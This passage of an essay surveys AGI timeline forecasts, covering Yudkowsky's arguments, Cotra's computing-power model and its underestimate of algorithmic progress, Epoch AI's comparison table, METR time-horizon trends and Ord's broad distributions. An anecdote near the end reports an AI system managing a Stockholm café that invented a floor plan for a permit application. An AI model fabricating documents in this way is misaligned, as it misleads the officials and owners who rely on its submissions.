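Yudkowsky argued that experts often cannot tell when a breakthrough is near, even if they are about to make it themselves. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later his team ran the first reactor. Someone who does not know how to build something feels much the same whether it is two years away or fifty. To know that AGI was decades away, researchers would need to know which pieces were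 missing and how hard each was to find, and Yudkowsky thought they would learn this only when AGI was close.

He also expected each breakthrough to leave people about as uncertain as before, because they still would not know how many more breakthroughs AGI required. Russell's count stayed at "several" from 2019 to 2026, which fits this prediction.

Yudkowsky also argued that researchers who say AGI is far off often stress how hard their current work is, but that the work gets easier as tools improve. He asked people on Twitter how many years it took before one computer science student could do in a week what had once taken the whole research community. The most common answer was five.

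At a conference, most of a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far away. Yudkowsky asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people answered. One said that a robot would not put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other said that no program would reach 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best programs then scored 50% to 60%, and within a few months one reached about 70%. Yudkowsky concluded that people who struggled to say what AI could not do in two years had no good basis for ruling things out for decades.

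Yudkowsky's historical cases have the same weakness as Russell's story about Szilard, because he chose them for being surprising. He accepted that people had also said "decades" when a technology really was decades away. He argued that the statement carries little information, so the cases support a wide forecast but not an early one.

These long, flat distributions don't support a late date for AGI. The Median Group's Pareto forecast gives a 96% chance that AGI will not arrive by 2030, which is a confident claim about the near future. Ignorance alone also doesn't determine which quantity the distribution should describe. A forecaster with no idea how many years AGI will take and one with no idea how much effort it will take can use the same distribution and get medians of 1,125 years and 28 years, respectively. McCarthy's "five to 500 years" has the same ambiguity.

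A flat forecast is more defensible as a starting point. In 2021, Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* used Davidson's figures to answer people who found talk of AGI this century too wild to take seriously. Davidson estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. People had been trying to build AGI for only about 65 years, so the coming decades could contain a large share of all the effort ever made. If they had been trying and failing for thousands of years, success in the next few decades would be unlikely.

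Karnofsky gave much higher probabilities than Davidson for AI that could automate scientific research: more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. His were higher because he took into account how AI was progressing, which Davidson had deliberately left out.

### From missing ideas to computing power

By then Cotra had drafted the most influential forecast based on computing power. She shared it in September 2020 with a post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, in which she warned that many of the draft's numbers were still changing. She was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

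She estimated how much computing power it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020, then estimated when somebody could afford that much. Better algorithms reduce the requirement every year, so she combined their effect with growth in actual computing power to get "effective" computing power.

Nobody knew how much computing would be needed, so Cotra estimated it from several comparisons with biology, including the computing a brain does in a lifetime, the size of the brain and all the computing done by evolution. The estimates ranged from about 10^24 to 10^52 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, she gave these comparisons 90% of the weight and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

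Cotra's uncertainty about the computing power required spanned a factor of 10^28, but it became a much smaller uncertainty about dates because computing power grows exponentially. She expected effective computing power to grow about 3.6-fold a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* At that rate, a 10^28-fold increase takes about 50 years. Her median date was 2052.

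Cotra's method still accounted for missing ideas, but she no longer had to count them. Some become part of the steady improvement in algorithms. A forecaster who thinks AI still lacks something important can also put more weight on very large computing requirements, because an enormous search can partly replace understanding, as it did in evolution. A commenter on Cotra's post similarly argued that people who thought data was the real obstacle could use her model by adjusting its inputs.

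Epoch AI compared forecasts and found that models based on details of how AI might be built gave earlier dates than models based on the record of similar cases. It published the estimates below, some of which it filled in by fitting a curve.

| Model | Type | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological comparisons | Inside view | 2031 | 2052 | After 2100 |
| Copying a human brain | Inside view | 2047 | 2064 | After 2100 |
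| Davidson's failed trials | Outside view | 2044 | After 2100 | After 2100 |
| Past transformations of the economy | Outside view | 2042 | After 2100 | After 3100 |
| Median Group's insights | Outside view | 2060 | After 3000 | After 3000 |
| Weighted average of the five | | 2032 | 2089 | 3022 |

Epoch AI suggested that the outside-view models' long tails correspond to futures in which AGI needs several breakthroughs that nobody foresees. These tails also make the weighted average of the models much later. Cotra's model had a median of 2052 and half of the total weight, but the average had a median of 2089 and didn't reach 90% probability for about a thousand years. The forecasts of people who gave their own overall judgement were much closer to Cotra's, with a combined median of 2045.

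Forecasts based on computing power don't necessarily give early dates. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put superforecasters' estimates of computing prices and spending into Cotra's model, which then gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. With Cotra's own inputs, the model gave 47% by 2050. The superforecasters' estimates led to a later forecast because they implied slower growth.

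Cotra's forecast has turned out to be too late because effective computing power grew faster than she expected, by about 10.7-fold a year according to Astral Codex Ten. She was nearly right about spending and chip prices, but she expected algorithms to become only about 30% more efficient each year, and the true figure was about 200%. She had based her estimate for algorithms mainly on one study of image recognition, then lowered it, and she said she had spent less time on it than on any other main input.

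Astral Codex Ten estimated that about twelve factors of ten remained to be covered in 2020. That would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, and under 12 years at 10.7-fold. When John Crox put the newer growth figures into Davidson's 2023 model, which also allows for AI speeding up its own development, its forecast date moved from 2043 to 2030.

The Pareto models assumed that the forecaster knew almost nothing about the rate. Cotra made nearly the opposite mistake by using single values for important rates as though she knew them. As a result, her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026. A few years earlier, the researcher Marius Hobbhahn had called the model overconfident because it used fixed values for computing prices and algorithms instead of ranges.

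Yudkowsky had objected to Cotra's forecast on other grounds. He expected researchers to discover a new approach before the 2050s if deep learning did not succeed first. This reasoning is the reverse of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's, because extra routes raise the chance of success, while extra requirements lower it. If two independent routes each have a 50% chance of working, there is a 75% chance that at least one works, but two independent requirements with the same chances are both met only 25% of the time. According to Astral Codex Ten, no new approach had replaced deep learning by 2026, but Yudkowsky had been right to expect an earlier date than Cotra's.

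### From computing power to measured trends

Since 2025, many forecasters have extrapolated what AI can do rather than what it costs to train. METR's time horizons are the most popular measure. According to 80,000 Hours, they doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and about every four months after that.

The AI Futures Project's model starts from this trend and adds the effect of AI on AI research. It forecasts when companies will have an "Automated Coder", an AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the first quarter of 2026, the project's Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An Automated Coder would not be AGI, but it could speed up work towards AGI.

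A forecaster can follow a measured trend of improvement in models without knowing which insights caused it or how many are still missing. But the forecaster still has to decide which level on the trend counts as human-level AI, so the uncertainty moves to that choice, as it did in Hanson's survey. For example, METR's tasks are mostly software, and a model could complete month-long programming jobs and still be unable to run a shop.

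80,000 Hours describes experiments on that gap. In one, an AI system managed a café in Stockholm. It hired two baristas, arranged electricity and usually ordered the food on time, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that could not cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Nobody has a good measure of whether AI is improving faster at clean tasks with checkable answers or at messy ones like these.

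Forecasts now put AGI much earlier, but many are still wide. According to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the average time to AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. In this March 2026 article, Ord argued that people should still have a broad distribution, because well-informed experts disagree and many of them are very unsure. Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AGI soon, thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at nearly all cognitive work. But his median was 2030, and he gave a 27% chance of it happening by 2028 and a 10% chance of it happening after 2050.

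Ord's own forecast for transformative AI had a median of 2038, 12 years away, and an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. Fallenstein and Mennen's Pareto forecast with an exponent of 1 had a median 60 years away and an 80% range of 7 to 540 years. The top of the range is 33 times the bottom for Ord and 81 times for Fallenstein and Mennen, compared with 3 times for the example with six breakthroughs. Ord is therefore still very uncertain, even though his median is much earlier. In a July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he still thought transformative AI was probably about a decade away.

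Some of the remaining uncertainty is about missing ideas. 80,000 Hours lists four reasons why AGI could still take until the mid-2030s or later:

- Nobody knows how many skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people.
- Current models may lack something essential, such as learning from few examples or having original insights.
- Training on problems with checkable answers may not help much with messier work.
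- Automating AI research may not speed it up much if computing power limits the number of experiments.

Growth in computing power could also slow down. 80,000 Hours expects the AI industry to be using a very large share of the world's chips by 2030, after which it could no longer grow by taking chips from other industries. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimated that if computing power grew only as fast as OpenAI's spending forecasts implied, a model with a 50% time horizon of one month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

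Progress in 2026 already makes both dates look late. 80,000 Hours reported in July that the best models could often complete tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours. If this time horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will reach a working month of about 170 hours between mid and late 2027, before the expected chip shortage begins.
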